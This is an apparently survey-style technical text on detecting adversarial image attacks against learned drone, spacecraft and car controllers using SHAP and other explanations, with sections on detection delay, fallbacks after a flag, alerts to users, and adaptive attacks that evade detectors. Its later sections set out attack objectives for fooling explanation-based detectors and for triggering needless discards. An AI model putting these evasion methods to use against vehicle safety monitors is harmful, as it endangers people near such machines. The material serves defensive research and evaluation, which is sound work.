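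They suspect that the convolutional detector misses attacks that barely change the steering. The numbers are consistent with this, since a detector that caught only the successful attacks, at most 61% of the total, and never raised a false alarm would have an accuracy of up to 80.5%. The recurrent detector must also flag many attacks that hardly affect the drone, because an accuracy of 90% on balanced data requires a true positive rate of at least 80%.

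### Explaining 48 values instead of 163,840

The five depth images contain 163,840 pixels in total, and explaining every pixel took more than 13 seconds per step. Hickling and colleagues used DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by comparing the network's activity on the current input with its activity on a set of background inputs. It passes the differences back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels.

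For the recurrent detector, they cut the policy in two. The first half, $h$, condenses the depth images $x$ into 48 numbers. The second half, $g$, combines these with the goal's bearing $b$ and distance $d$ to produce the commands. DeepSHAP then explains only the second half:

$$g\big(h(x), b, d\big) \approx \phi_0 + \phi_b + \phi_d + \sum_{j=1}^{48} \phi_j,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average output on the background inputs. In a recorded flight, the sum of the SHAP values followed the actual turning rate closely, apart from a small constant gap. The detector ignores $\phi_b$ and $\phi_d$ because the attack affects only the images.

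The number of values falls by a factor of about 3,400 and the explanation time by a factor of about 700. Much of the speedup probably comes from skipping the image-processing layers, where most of the computation happens. But the 48 values don't correspond to places in the image, so an alert can't show the user which part of the scene looked suspicious.

The table adds up the published times for one step. The last column shows how far the drone would fly in that time at an assumed top speed of 1.5 metres a second.

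| Detector | Test accuracy | Policy | SHAP values | Detector | Total | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 56% | 0.053 s | 13.14 s | 0.056 s | 13.25 s | 19.9 m |
| Convolutional | 80% | 0.052 s | 13.33 s | 0.162 s | 13.54 s | 20.3 m |
| Recurrent | 90% | 0.056 s | 0.019 s | 0.001 s | 0.076 s | 0.11 m |

With the convolutional detector, the drone could reach the goal before the first result arrived. The text of the study gives an even longer explanation time, about 21 seconds. The recurrent detector adds only 0.02 seconds to a step, so the system can hold each command until the detector has cleared it. Hickling and colleagues don't name the hardware they used, and a small onboard computer might be slower.

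### How far the drone travels before it stops

Computing time is only part of the delay, because a detector that reads ten steps may need several attacked ones before it raises a flag. If it needs $k$ steps of length $T$, and the drone flies at speed $v$ and brakes at a rate $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = vkT + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose the detector needs five steps of 0.076 seconds each and the drone brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres a second, the drone stops within 0.95 metres, which is enough if the attack starts 1.5 metres from an obstacle. At 10 metres a second, it needs about 20 metres to stop, including nearly 4 metres before it starts to brake.

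Hickling and colleagues don't report how many attacked steps the recurrent detector needs. They generated a clean and an attacked version of every step, so the attacked training samples may consist of ten consecutive attacked steps. The attack in the flight test lasted five steps, so at least half of each ten-step input to the detector would have been clean. Its accuracy on such mixed sequences could be much lower than 90%.

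Another project used real drone hardware connected to a simulation. According to heise's *SHIELD*, its system, which looks for anomalies in a drone's sensor, control and drive data, took 0.21 seconds on average to detect an attack and 0.36 seconds to recover. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 5.7 metres while the system detects an attack and recovers.

### What stopping the drone achieves

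The detector gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and the drone stops if the score exceeds 0.5. Hickling and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no real recourse" after detection and leave finding a correct command to future work.

The paper reports no completion rate with the detector switched on. The detector couldn't raise that rate, because a drone stops for good when an input is flagged and so doesn't reach the goal. At best it would turn crashes into safe stops, so the useful comparison would be the number of crashes with and without it. The detector would also stop some drones that would have finished the course, including those under attacks too weak to affect their steering.

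Stopping the drone also helps some attackers. Hickling and colleagues mention the risk that an attacker might keep the drone away from its goal, and such an attacker would only need to trigger the detector.

False alarms could be just as disruptive. Even at top speed, the flight takes at least 13 seconds, or about 175 steps of 0.076 seconds. If each clean step had an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, 83% of unattacked flights would end in a false stop. The real share would probably be lower, because false alarms tend to come in clusters.

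The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) points out that skipping suspicious observations works when the agent doesn't have to act on every one. A flying drone always needs some command, even if only to hover, so the controller must still choose one when an input is discarded.

Hickling and colleagues also left attacks on the detectors to future work. Their attacker knew the policy but aimed only to change the steering.

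### Later work on spacecraft

Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to spacecraft in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*. They studied a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from camera images so that another spacecraft can approach it. For each of the network's nine outputs, the detector takes in the SHAP values of 1,000 neurons. It is also an LSTM, but its sequence is the nine sets of values from a single frame, so it doesn't need to wait for later frames.

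Its average accuracy was 99.21% in simulation and 96.29% on photographs of a scale model. These averages include some very strong attacks, with budgets of up to half the brightness range. At the smallest budget, 0.01, accuracy on the photographs was 90.44%.

Wang and colleagues also measured how long an attack had to last to make the approach fail. With a budget of 0.5, five attacked frames were enough if the attack began 10 metres from the satellite, but 20 were needed if it began at 60 metres. With a budget of 0.01, even 20 frames never made the approach fail. The results for budgets in between are erratic, with 0.05 often doing more damage than 0.1, so each result may come from a single run.

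Wang and Aouf (2024), in *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, returned to reinforcement learning with a simulated Mars lander that steers by images of only 24 by 24 pixels. Without attacks, all 300 test landings succeeded. They then ran 30 landings at each of five budgets, using FGSM for up to 30 steps in a row, with the detector running throughout:

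| Budget | Accuracy of the detector | Landings that succeeded, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 84.0% | 30 |
| 5/255 | 98.9% | 12 |
| 10/255 | 99.4% | 6 |
| 15/255 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 20/255 | 99.6% | 0 |

(The published average success rate is 48.67%, but 49 landings out of 150 is 32.67%.)

The detector did worst against an attack that caused no failed landings. This is encouraging, but a stronger attack with a budget of 1/255 might cause failures that the detector also misses. Hickling and colleagues had already switched from FGSM to BIM because FGSM was too weak at small budgets. They also tested only 30 landings, so the attack could have a true failure rate of nearly 10% and still have caused no failures in the test.

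The system recorded the detector's flags but didn't act on them, so the landing rates show the damage from the attacks and not the benefit of detection. Wang and Aouf say they haven't thoroughly examined what to do after a flag. Neither spacecraft study reports computing times, although both explain internal features instead of pixels to save time.

The European Space Agency funded this work, and its summary, *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), describes two harder tests. In one, a projector cast the attack pattern onto the model satellite, and the detection rate fell to 80%. The summary suggests that lighting and the camera's image processing may explain the drop.

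The other test stopped the attack on the Mars lander after 30 steps, by which time the lander was in situations it had never encountered in training. The detector then had to tell attacked images from clean but unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy was 90.16%, compared with 96.06% when the attack continued until touchdown. A detector based on a transformer, a newer type of network for sequences, scored 92.92% and 97.89% in the same two cases. An operator who wants to resume normal control after an attack needs the detector to work in these unfamiliar situations.

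In *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, Wang told Quadir that the main aim is to reduce the effect of attacks on guidance. Wang also said the group is now working to make the networks themselves more robust.

### Testing a vehicle with its safeguards switched on

Other researchers have measured what happens when a safeguard can intervene, though none of their systems uses explanations. *Aero-VPA* (2026) flew a learned drone controller through the same simulated missions with and without a safety shield that could take over from it. There was no attacker. For one version of the controller, the results were:

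| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crash | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 2.8% | 23.3% |

The separate counts of crashes and timeouts indicate that some missions the shield kept from crashing probably ran out of time instead. Because the missions were matched, the study could also count how many succeeded only without the shield (12) and how many succeeded only with it (68). The same test on the attacked drone would show whether the crashes its detector prevents outnumber the flights it stops from being completed.

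Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) did include attacks in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, with simulated detectors of different quality. Their robot works out its position by matching camera images to a stored map. It can travel at two speeds, and at any point on the route the chance of attack is 70% at one speed and 10% at the other. After the detector raises ten flags, the robot tries both speeds briefly and continues at whichever produces fewer flags.

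A detector with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25% roughly halved the average position error. For one matching method in an office, the error fell from 0.83 to 0.42 metres. A detector with both rates at 50% gave no consistent improvement. The largest errors, of more than 30 metres, hardly changed even with the best detector.

A false positive rate of 25% would make a drone that stops at the first flag unusable. This robot can tolerate that rate because it acts only after ten flags, and a false alarm does little more than briefly change its speed. The simulated errors were also independent of one another, which makes counting flags more reliable than it would be with a real detector.

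A safeguard can also make the mission go worse even when it blocks an attacker. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) simulates a group of drones collecting data from ground sensors. A language model uses the sensors' reports to plan the drones' visits, and the attacker falsifies those reports. When a detector rejects a report, the system uses the last one it accepted.

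The drones carried out the attacker's exact plan in 6.6% of steps without a defence and 0.1% with the detectors. But the old reports led to poor plans, and data loss was 79% higher with one detector and 74% higher with another than with no defence. A separate check that corrected lopsided plans detected no attacks but cut the data loss from the attack by 37.5%.

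## What the controller and the user do after a flag

Once the system discards a suspicious input, the controller has to act without it. The drone in the previous section stopped. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies of monitors for learned vision systems don't investigate what the machine should do after a flag.

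Even a short gap in the data can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated a car on a highway and made the vehicle ahead vanish from its laser-scanner data. When the vehicle vanished for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision, compared with none in normal driving. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. A rule that slowed the car whenever detections became unstable cut the collision rate to 9.4% but added 6.8% to travel time.

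Ganiuly and colleagues injected these errors directly instead of staging an attack, but a detector that withholds sensor data can cause the same gap. At 30 frames a second, 0.4 seconds is 12 discarded frames in a row. The software should therefore record a discarded frame as "unknown", not "nothing there", so that the controller can slow down.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | When it is safe | What it needs |
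|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still is safe, as for a slow warehouse robot | Room to stop and a rule for starting again |
| Hold the last command | For a fraction of a second, in a scene that changes slowly | A sound last command and a time limit |
| Use another sensor | The attack can't reach both sensors | A sensor that measures what the controller needs to know |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The backup doesn't rely on the attacked input | A backup that can handle the situation alone |
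| Repair the input | A wrong repair does little harm | A fast repair method with a known error rate |
| Hand over to a person | There is time to take over | An attentive person and an early warning |

Stopping is the usual choice for complex machines, but Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may be unsafe for a car on a highway. In simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. The gap between vehicles then fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the affected runs, raising the risk of a rear-end collision. A car that braked hard at every flag would create the same risk. Slowing down and pulling over is gentler, but the car has to find a place to do so while part of its vision is missing.

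Holding the last command works only briefly. If a car on a straight road holds its steering as it enters a bend of radius $R$, then after $t$ seconds at speed $v$ it has drifted from its lane by roughly

$$d \approx \frac{(vt)^2}{2R}.$$

At 50 km/h on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the drift is 0.24 metres after half a second and 0.96 metres after a second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it leaves the lane in just under a second. If the last command came from an attacked frame that the detector missed, holding it also prolongs the attack.

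A second sensor helps if it measures the property in doubt. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that use a laser scanner or another camera to check the position and shape of objects. A laser scanner can confirm an obstacle ahead but not the number on a speed limit sign.

The backup controller has a similar limitation. In the "simplex" design, a learned controller normally operates the machine, and a simpler, safer one takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Ferreira and colleagues say such a backup is hard to build for machines that depend on vision, because it often needs the same learned perception. A drone that can hover without its camera has a usable backup, but a car in traffic still has to detect other vehicles.

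For a network monitor, the equivalent choice is between letting a flagged connection through and blocking it. Letting it through may admit an intruder, while blocking it cuts off a legitimate user if the flag is a false alarm. The system could instead hold the connection for a slower check, if the application can tolerate the delay.

A car can hand over control only if someone is ready to take it. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) explains that at level 3 of driving automation, the driver may do other things but must be prepared to take over at any moment. At levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready, so the car can't depend on a handover.

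### How much warning a monitor can give

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, measured how early a monitor that uses explanations can warn of trouble. They built the monitor for unexpected conditions, not attackers. It checks a neural network that steers a simulated car from camera images, and computes an attention map for each image by averaging the gradients of 20 noisy copies.

The monitor reduces each map to one number. Stocco and colleagues tried the map's average value, its change since the previous frame, and the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. The monitor takes the highest or the average number in each one-second window and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold for an expected false positive rate of 5% in normal driving.

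The tests covered 349 failures in which the car left the road. Some occurred in bad weather or poor light, and others after deliberate faults in the training or design of the steering network. These results are for three seconds before the failure and come from one of the best versions, which uses the largest change between frames. SelfOracle is an earlier monitor that looks for unusual camera images without using explanations.

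| Conditions | Failures ThirdEye predicted | ThirdEye warnings that were correct | Failures SelfOracle predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and lighting | 100% | 30% | 77% |
| Milder weather | 94% | 33% | 93% |
| Faulty steering network | 100% | 69% | 54% |

At the simulated speed of 30 miles per hour, the car covers 40 metres in three seconds. That leaves plenty of room to brake, but little time for a driver to look up and work out what is wrong. False alarms are a bigger obstacle to handing control to the driver. If 5% of one-second windows set off the alarm in normal driving, the driver gets a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

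ThirdEye outperformed SelfOracle most when the steering network was faulty and the camera images were normal. Adversarial images also look almost normal, so this result is mildly encouraging for detectors that use explanations. The warning time is less likely to hold for attacks, because snow stays in view while the steering gets worse, whereas an attack can begin in a single frame, when it does the most damage.

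### Correcting the label instead of discarding the input

In driving, an input that needs classifying can't be thrown away, according to Kao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*. They propose using an explanation to restore the correct label. Their more successful method uses iGOS, which searches for the parts of an image that matter most to the predicted class:

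1. Make a blurred copy $x_b$ of the flagged image $x^*$.
2. Search for a mask $M$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that lowers the score of the attacker's class when the low-valued pixels are blurred.
3. Blend the two images, $x_r = M \odot x^* + (1-M) \odot x_b$.
4. Classify the repaired image $x_r$.

The method aims to weaken the pixels that support the wrong label while keeping those that support the right one. Kao and colleagues tested seven attacks on each dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest share of attacked images that ended up with the correct label. The autoencoder, included for comparison, rebuilds the whole image without using an explanation.

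| Data | Autoencoder | iGOS | JPEG compression, then iGOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50–76% | 85–97% | 88–97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29–73% | 47–87% | 42–94% |
| ImageNet (15 classes) | 64–71% | 50–87% | 73–98% |

The method clearly works on some images, but the ImageNet results come from very little data. Most of those percentages are exact fractions with denominators between 23 and 29, which suggests fewer than 30 test images per attack. The gains don't always come from the explanation, either. Against Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet, JPEG compression alone restored 87% of the labels, the same as iGOS alone.

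Kao and colleagues also say that driving leaves no time for computationally expensive corrections. But iGOS runs an optimisation with integrated gradients for each image. They did not report running times or test on driving images.

They assume a detector that never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that it catches 80% of attacks and the repair restores the correct label in 70% of those. If the system discards flagged inputs, 20% of attacks deliver a wrong label to the controller. If it repairs them, the figure is 44%, because 24% of attacks get a flag and keep a wrong label. For a flagged attack, repair with success rate $r$ is the better choice only if

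$$(1-r)\,C_{\text{wrong}} < C_{\text{missing}},$$

where the two costs are those of acting on a wrong label and of having no label. With $r = 0.7$, a wrong label must cost less than 3.3 times as much as a missing one.

False alarms could be a reason to repair flagged inputs instead of discarding them. When attacks are rare, most flagged inputs are clean, and a repair that leaves their labels unchanged would make those flags nearly harmless. Kao and colleagues showed this effect for only a few clean images, using their other method. They found that blurring disturbed the classification less than deleting pixels did.

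The system could also report a less specific label. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that if it cannot distinguish a car from a truck, it could report "vehicle", which may be enough for the controller to brake.

### Acting on a predicted frame

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, had already proposed a way to keep acting during an attack. They trained a network to predict the current video frame from earlier frames and the actions taken. The policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each possible action, then processes both the observed frame $x_t$ and the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$. The detector flags the observed frame if

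$$\|\pi(\hat{x}_t) - \pi(x_t)\|_1 > H,$$

where $H$ is a threshold. After a flag, the agent acts on the predicted frame. The earlier frames may also be under attack, but Lin and colleagues expect this to matter little because the attacker designed the changes to fool the policy, not the predictor.

This method was tested on five Atari games, with a million training frames for each. Agents using it kept scoring well even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames, while agents that took a random action after a flag did not.

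A predicted frame can stay useful longer than a held command because it allows for movement. But the detector and the fallback depend on the same prediction. If the predictor gets a clean scene wrong, the two sets of probabilities may differ, and the agent then discards the good frame and acts on the bad prediction. Such errors are less likely in Atari games, which are fairly predictable, than in traffic, where a pedestrian can step out from behind a van. Lin and colleagues limit the method to simulations and controlled settings, such as indoor robotics, where an accurate predictor is feasible.

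### Attacks on a complete driving system

How long a fallback must last depends on the attack. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. In one attack, sound waves disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

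| Blur attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th step, about twice a second | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th step | 18 | 26.1 |
| Every step | 0.13 | 1.5 |

The simulation runs at 20 steps a second, so if one frame in every 11 is blurred and the detector catches it, the controller can hold its last command for 0.05 seconds until the next clean frame arrives. An attack on every step leaves no clean camera frames, so the car needs another way to drive or stop. A sensible rule might hold the command for the first few flags and then start slowing down.

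All the driving tests used one route of 1,130 metres, and some results are erratic. Strong electromagnetic interference reduced Transfuser's score to 0.26 when applied at every step, but left it at 100 when applied at every fourth step. The attacks changed only the camera images, so spare sensors don't guarantee protection if the system keeps using the attacked one.

Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its actions, and Sahu and colleagues credit this controller for Interfuser's smaller losses. The controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time even without an attack.

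Their detector looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between consecutive frames, instead of using explanations. It classified all 4,450 test images correctly, but its training data included the same three kinds of attack, and the attacks weren't designed to evade it. Only 1,780 of the test images were clean, so its false positive rate could still be high enough to cause a false alarm every 30 seconds.

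Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt or a backup controller with prepared manoeuvres such as parking, but leave both to future work. The driving score, like the drone's completion rate, would be a poor test of either one, because a safe halt leaves the route unfinished.

### Provoking discards on purpose

As with the drone, an attacker who only wants to stop the machine has to trigger the detector. An ordinary attack that the detector catches is enough, and a more sensitive detector can be easier to trigger.

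An attacker may even be able to do it without changing the classifier's answer. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that alters an image's explanation while keeping its label. The attacker finds the classifier's second choice for the image, takes a picture that the classifier confidently places in that class, and faintly blends that picture's most important features into the original. This requires the classifier's outputs and explanations, but no access to its internals.

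In one setting, Pesce and colleagues blended in the top 10% of features at a weight of 6%. On a vision transformer, this changed the SHAP explanation by 109% of its original total size, compared with 56% for random noise, but confidence in the predicted class moved by only about 2.4 percentage points. On a ResNet-18, the explanation changed by 53%, barely more than the 50% caused by noise.

The claim that this attack would cause needless discards is an inference, because Pesce and colleagues didn't test a detector. An explanation can change and still look normal. The attack seems most likely to trigger detectors that look for traces of two classes, which can appear in the SHAP signatures of Fidel and colleagues.

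If it works, the flagged image will look normal and have the correct label, so a person checking it would probably call it a false alarm. If this happens often enough, an operator might raise the threshold or switch the detector off.

Requiring several flags in a row makes it harder for an attacker to force discards, but one who can keep up the disturbance would still succeed. When Ganiuly and colleagues required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking, needless braking fell by 63.7%. It is safer to choose a fallback that does little harm when an attacker triggers it, such as slowing down instead of braking hard.

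### What to tell the user

A driver who may have to take over needs to know what the car is doing, whether to act and how soon. An analyst who reviews the flag later can use more detail. An explanation that is useful for detection won't necessarily be useful to a person.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without specialist knowledge to judge whether a classifier had labelled images correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The images were a mix of natural and adversarial ones. The table shows the average share of correct judgements:

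| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Heat maps made little difference to how accurately people judged labels on ImageNet. People did about as well with a map that only marked the most prominent object as with maps that explained the classifier. About two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group judging dog breeds.

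On the adversarial ImageNet images alone, people who saw similar training images were right 75% of the time, about four percentage points more than those who saw only the classifier's confidence. On adversarial dog images, people did best when they saw only the confidence, and adding an explanation tended to make them accept the wrong breed. Heat maps often highlighted a broad part of the dog's body without showing what distinguished the breed.

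Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. Those shown GradCAM heatmaps judged 32 of 46 adversarial images correctly (70%), and those shown similar training images judged 47 of 64 correctly (73%). The difference is too small to be strong evidence that either kind of explanation helps more.

None of the participants knew which images were adversarial, and no detector had flagged any of the images, so the study can't show how people respond to an alert. It also left out plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, which many of the detectors described earlier rely on, because in a pilot their maps were too noisy to be useful to people.

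For now, there is little reason to make the heat map the main part of an alert. A reviewer would probably get more from the original input, the predicted label and its confidence, and, if the classes are easy to tell apart, similar training examples. The alert should also include the share of past flags that turned out to be real attacks, since a reviewer who expects most flags to be real will misjudge the false ones. A count of recent flags from the same camera or network address could reveal a deliberate attempt to force discards, even if each flagged input looks harmless by itself.

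## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Most of the detection rates in earlier sections come from attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. Such attacks can leave a trace because nobody tried to hide it. Once a detector is in service, attackers have a reason to hide the trace, and they may be able to get a copy of the detector to practise on.

### Ten detectors bypassed

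Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and got past all of them. None of the ten used attributions. They looked at pixels, at activity inside the network, or at how the classifier responded to blurring and random changes. The tests covered three kinds of attacker:

- A *zero-knowledge* attacker doesn't know that there is a detector. This is the ordinary attack.
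- A *perfect-knowledge* attacker has the classifier and the detector, with all their parameters.
- A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows how the defender built and trained the detector, but has neither the finished detector nor its exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even against the zero-knowledge attacker, partly because the original tests used weak attacks. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial images made with FGSM and JSMA. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images.

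Other detectors passed the ordinary test and failed only when the attacker knew about them. The last two columns give the average $L_2$ size of the change that the attacker needed:

| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Success of informed attack | Change needed without detector | Change needed with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier, MNIST | 98.5% | 100% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
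| Separate network that inspects the image, MNIST | 98% | 100% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Dropout, MNIST | 75% | 98% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 98% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout detector runs the classifier about 30 times with random neurons switched off each time, and flags images whose predictions vary. It was the hardest detector to evade, but the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked the same as the originals.

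Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed with knowledge of the dropout detector still left 60% of the images detected. They worked out why the search was failing and changed its objective so that each image had to fool many randomly altered copies of the network. The attack then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. Researchers who test their own detector have less incentive to keep improving the attack.

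Keeping the detector secret helped very little. In one test, the attacker and the defender each trained a network with the extra "adversarial" class on half of the training data. Images made to fool the attacker's network also fooled the defender's 98% of the time, the same rate as with no detector.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One worked on MNIST because the borders of the digit images are almost always black and ordinary attacks disturb them. An attacker can leave the borders unchanged, and the signal didn't exist on CIFAR-10. Another detector relied on adversarial images looking less typical of their class than clean ones, but on CIFAR-10 they looked more typical than the originals 80% of the time. PASA's signals also point in opposite directions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so some of its results may depend on a quirk of the data too.

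### Two goals in one objective

An adaptive attack on a detector that reads explanations needs a wrong label and an explanation that looks normal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, combine the two in one objective. In the notation used so far, it is

$$\min_{x^*}\; L_{\text{label}}\big(F(x^*), t\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}\big(\phi(x^*), m\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^*-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

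The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the attacker's chosen label $t$. The second term is the squared distance between the attribution $\phi(x^*)$ and a target attribution $m$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

For a particular detector, a tester should replace the second term with whatever that detector measures. If the detector flags inputs whose score $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the natural penalty is $\max\{s(x^*) - \tau,\, 0\}$, which is zero once the input passes.

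In the four-pixel example, a detector can force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. Without a detector, the attacker needs an $L_\infty$ budget of just over 0.075 to change the clean image's classification from "obstacle" to "clear". Suppose a detector flags any image whose leave-one-out scores have an interquartile range above 0.25, the clean image's value. If the attacker keeps pushing all four pixels in the FGSM direction, the image does not pass the detector until the budget reaches about 0.17.

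A better attack succeeds with 0.155, by blacking out pixel 2 instead of brightening it. The leave-one-out scores are then −0.09, 0, −0.23 and 0.53, with an interquartile range of 0.23. Blacking out pixel 2 moves the image back towards "obstacle", but it also removes one of the two large scores, and the other doesn't affect the interquartile range. A tester who tried only the FGSM direction would overestimate the protection.

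### How closely an attack can match a clean explanation

Zhang and colleagues call their attack ADV². They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a randomly chosen wrong label. The target explanation was the one the classifier gave for the unaltered photograph. They attacked four explanation methods:

- plain gradient
- the class activation map
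- MASK, which searches for the smallest part of the image whose replacement with noise destroys the prediction
- RTS, a separate network trained to draw the map in one pass.

The attack produced the chosen label for at least 96% of images in every combination of network and method. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the attacked map and the clean one on a ResNet, on a scale from 0 to 1:

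| Explanation method | Ordinary PGD | ADV² | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 60% |
| Class activation map | 0.22 | 0.05 | 77% |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 68% |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped, dividing the area common to both maps by the area that either one covers. ADV² scored above 0.5 with every method and above 0.9 with RTS. For MASK on the ResNet, the overlap was 0.65, compared with 0.21 for ordinary PGD. The results were similar for a classifier that diagnoses skin lesions.

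These tests didn't include a detector that uses explanations, so they can't show how often ADV² would evade one. The remaining differences might still reveal an attack, especially with plain gradient. But an attacker can use any map the detector accepts and doesn't have to match a particular one.

A map copied from the clean image could also look wrong for the new label, and Ko and Lim's autoencoders check for this by comparing each map with those typical of the predicted class. But Zhang and colleagues could also choose the map freely. When they took target maps from photographs of unrelated classes, ADV² still produced the chosen label every time, with maps close to the targets. They also used random rectangles and circles as targets. The attacked maps differed from these shapes by 0.04 to 0.15 on average, and from the clean maps by 0.16 to 0.50. An attacker could presumably choose a map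 that suits the false label just as easily.

Adding a second, unrelated detector worked only until the attack was adapted to evade it. Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for instance by smoothing it, and flags the image if the prediction changes. One smoothing filter caught about 99% of the ADV² images aimed at MASK or RTS. After Zhang and colleagues added feature squeezing to the attack's objective, the same filter caught 16.5% of those aimed at MASK and 3.4% of those aimed at RTS. The explanation maps for the attacked images stayed about as close to those for the clean images as before.

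### Why an explanation can look normal when the label is wrong

Zhang and colleagues argue that each explanation method captures only part of what the classifier is doing. Plain gradient gives the slope of the output at one point. A class activation map shows activity in a late layer, and MASK relates the input to the output without using the network's internals. RTS relies on its own encoder, which may behave differently from the classifier. A complete explanation would have to change whenever the decision changed, but with a partial one, an attacker can alter tens of thousands of pixel values and only has to keep the explained part looking normal.

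They support this with a test of whether a forgery made for one method also fools the others. Each row below is an attack on the ResNet and each column is a method that reads the result. The numbers are again average differences from the clean map:

| Attack aimed at | Plain gradient | Class activation map | MASK | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only (PGD) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Classifier and plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
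| Classifier and class activation map | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Classifier and MASK | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Classifier and RTS | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Most forgeries aimed at one explanation method produce maps under the other methods that are about as abnormal as those from an ordinary attack, and forgeries made for MASK produce far more abnormal maps under RTS. But forgeries of class activation maps came closer to the clean maps than ordinary PGD did on all three other methods. A detector that combines several methods should therefore be harder to fool, though Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can include all of them in the objective. ExAD's 88% detection rate doesn't cover that case, because each adaptive attack in its test targeted only one method.

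Integrated gradients should be harder to forge, because its scores have to add up to the change in output from the baseline. If an attack changes a class's output, the scores for that class must change by at least as much in total:

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x^*) - \mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1 \ge |F(x^*) - F(x)|.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this and conclude that the attacker's two goals conflict, but they acknowledge that the conflict may be too weak to prevent an attack. When the output is a probability, it can change by at most 1, and the attacker can spread that change over thousands of pixels.

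The inequality also applies only if both explanations are for the same class. A detector usually computes the explanation for whichever class the classifier predicts, so if an attack changes the prediction from "car" to "cat", the two explanations are for different classes. Their scores can then have the same total. In the four-pixel classifier, the scores for "obstacle" on the clean image sum to 0.45, and so do the scores for "clear" after the attack with a budget of 0.15.

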